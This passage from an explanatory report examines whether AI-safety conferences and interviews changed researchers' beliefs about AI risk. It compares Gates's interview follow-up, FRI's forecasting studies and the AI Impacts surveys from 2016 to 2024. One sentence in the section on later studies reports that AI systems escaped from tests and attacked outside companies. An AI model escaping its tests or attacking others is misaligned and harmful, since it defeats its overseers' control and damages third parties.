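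Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the 97 people interviewed, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 percent of those who replied (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent (about 12 people) said it had led them to do something new at work. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on anyone else's beliefs, the first group would still be 43 percent of all 97.

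These figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger. The follow-up finished before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot can't have caused the effect.

But the follow-up question was very vague. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates asked only a yes-or-no question: "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" A researcher could answer yes after becoming more worried, becoming less worried, or learning that some colleagues worry. Gates did not ask for a probability before and after, so the answers don't show how much anyone's beliefs changed. Gates had also given up time for the interview, which made it slightly rude to answer "no".

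There was no comparison group either. Asking specifically about the interview partly makes up for this, but people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

The answers about work are harder to explain as politeness, since a respondent had to have done something. But none of the people who took a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates called strange. Perhaps they did something small, such as reading a paper or raising the subject with a student, and would never have called it alignment research. The result also gives conference organisers a reason to be cautious about judging success by the enthusiasm people show on the last day, as they tend to do.

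Gates also looked for traits that predicted a researcher's reaction. People who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to sympathise with the arguments. Newcomers may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, though Gates was unsure of this. If both patterns are real, an organiser has to choose between inviting people who will agree more readily at the meeting and inviting newcomers, whose opinions are more likely to change.

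### From paid forecasters to invited professors

FRI's results suggest that discussion changes little, and Gates's suggest that one conversation can affect half of those who have it. The difference is probably due largely to who took part. FRI's superforecasters had to write down a number and defend it for weeks or months, and many of the specialists had built careers on the dangers they were forecasting. Gates's researchers often had no settled opinion to defend. The professors who came to Puerto Rico and Asilomar fell between these two groups. They had reputations to think about, and though most worked on other problems, several had already discussed AI's risks.

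FRI also measured how far people's probability estimates moved, while Gates asked whether the discussion had a lasting effect. A superforecaster whose estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent could truthfully have told Gates that it did, and a researcher who told Gates so might have moved no further. If FRI had asked only Gates's question, it might have reported that the discussion succeeded.

It isn't clear whether three days together would persuade people more than FRI's online exchanges did. Conference guests can see which colleagues agree with an argument, and they can ask embarrassingly basic questions over dinner. People also find it harder to dismiss an argument when they like the person making it. Online participants get none of this, but FRI's had months to check what they were told and rewards for getting it right. Someone persuaded by a likeable colleague at a conference may go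 home, read the opposing arguments and return to their old opinion.

A meeting can also make people willing to say in public what they already think, which neither study tried to measure. FRI gave participants reasons to state their best estimates, and Gates spoke to researchers one at a time and kept their names out of the published transcripts, so nobody had to fear looking foolish in front of a professor. If greater willingness to speak publicly was the main effect of the Puerto Rico conference, a study of private opinions would have found no effect there.

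### How the whole field moved

A useful comparison is how opinions changed among researchers who never attended a meeting. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which received an FLI grant in 2015 and has four times surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

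The two most important questions here are by what year researchers think there is a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and how likely they think a terrible outcome is. High-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of a terrible outcome |
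|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The figures in the last column come from two questions. Respondents in 2016 gave a probability that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, as Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found the same median for that question. The 2024 figure is for a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, for which the median answer was 5 percent in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

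A shift among a few researchers in every hundred could have moved the median from 5 to 10 percent. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers, so the median stays at 5 until slightly more than half of respondents say 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024, 51 percent did, taking three versions of the question together.

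The estimates of timing hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved twelve years earlier in a single year. Yet researchers gave the same median risk in 2023 as before. Bengio became alarmed when he concluded that human-level AI might be near, but the typical respondent evidently did not react the same way, or at least not at once.

The wording of the question greatly affects these answers. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, though the two events are logically close to the same. This gap is about three times as large as the total shift between 2016 and 2024, so the trend in answers to one question is more trustworthy than any particular date.

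Each survey also used a new sample of researchers, so the series shows how opinion among respondents moved, but not whether individual researchers changed their minds. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, of which it could use 1,580. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the companies building the most advanced systems, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

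### Safety research became popular first

The 2016 survey measured opinion in the field about a year after the Puerto Rico conference. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 percent thought it was probably right. AI Impacts also showed them an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal. About 70 percent called this at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60 percent thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI.

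In the same survey, 47 percent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2019, and 68 percent wanted safety to have a higher priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, 72 percent wanted more safety research.

Most of this increase came between 2016 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. During that time FLI held the Asilomar conference and its first grant-holders published their papers. This result fits the idea that FLI's conferences influenced the field better than any other survey result does.

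The increase is still weak evidence that the conferences changed researchers' opinions. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost any engineer would support. The 2016 wording emphasized reducing risks more, so some of the increase may come from the change of question. Rapid progress in AI and press reports of biased algorithms could also have made researchers more interested in safety, even without the conferences.

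Researchers had come to want more safety work, but the typical researcher did not think a catastrophe was any more likely. Zhang and colleagues found a median estimate of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5 percent in 2016 and 2022 on a similar but not identical question. If FLI's meetings contributed to the increased support for safety work, they did so by making the work seem worthwhile, which was FLI's stated aim for Puerto Rico.

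### Why a hundred guests cannot explain a change in the field

The guest lists were tiny compared with the field. Suppose that 80 of the people at Asilomar were AI researchers with no previous worry about catastrophe, which is generous, and that the conference convinced every one of them. Nearly 20,000 people were on the mailing list for the latest AI Impacts survey, so the converts would make up

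80 / 20,000 = 0.4%

of the field, too few for any of these surveys to detect. To raise the share of worried researchers by eight percentage points, or 1,600 people, each of the 80 would have to convince 19 others. A professor who teaches, edits a journal or runs a scientific society could conceivably do that over several years. But none of the published results separate researchers who had attended a meeting, or worked with someone who had, from those who hadn't.

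The dates also provide little evidence that the conferences changed opinion. Expected timelines changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. FLI's three conferences were long over by then, and the first IDAIS meeting took place in the same month that AI Impacts was collecting its 2023 responses. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, as did FLI's pause letter and the statement on extinction. By December 2024, only 47 people had signed an IDAIS statement.

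The surveys are more useful for checking whether FLI's guests resembled their colleagues. In FLI's poll at Puerto Rico, the median AI researcher gave 2045 as the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. A year later, the median in AI Impacts' survey of the wider field was 2061. The two surveys defined the technology differently, and a few days of talks may have changed some guests' estimates. But the simplest explanation for the 16-year gap is that people who expected human-level AI soon were more likely to be invited and more likely to attend.

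### What later studies add

The three discussion studies measured persuasion before most people had used an AI agent. Since then, AI systems have escaped from tests and attacked outside companies, which is directly relevant to the sceptics' expectation that trouble would be slow and visible. FRI does not appear to have asked its 22 participants whether the events of 2026 changed their estimates.

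Later researchers have collected opinions from larger groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, normally see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual.

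That sounds far more alarming than anything in the AI Impacts surveys, but the experts used a much lower threshold. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so one very bad cyberattack might be enough. The five risks they considered most severe included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. People in a Delphi study can also move towards the group's average because they dislike being the odd one out, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove that anyone heard a better argument. Conference organisers can learn from the study that hundreds of busy experts can be persuaded to answer the same kind of questionnaire more than once.

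Other surveys show that the probability people assign to extinction reveals little about what they worry about. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. In the December 2024 survey, 83 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. About a third of researchers would have been most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, about a third if it developed more slowly, and most of the rest if it kept its current pace. A conference could therefore convince a scientist that extinction is a real possibility, and that scientist might still worry more about deepfakes.

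FRI now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same group of experts repeatedly over several years, so researchers can see who changed an estimate and when. If some panel members attended a meeting and others with similar opinions did not, those who stayed away would form the comparison group that FLI, SAIF and the organisers of the Rome assembly lacked.
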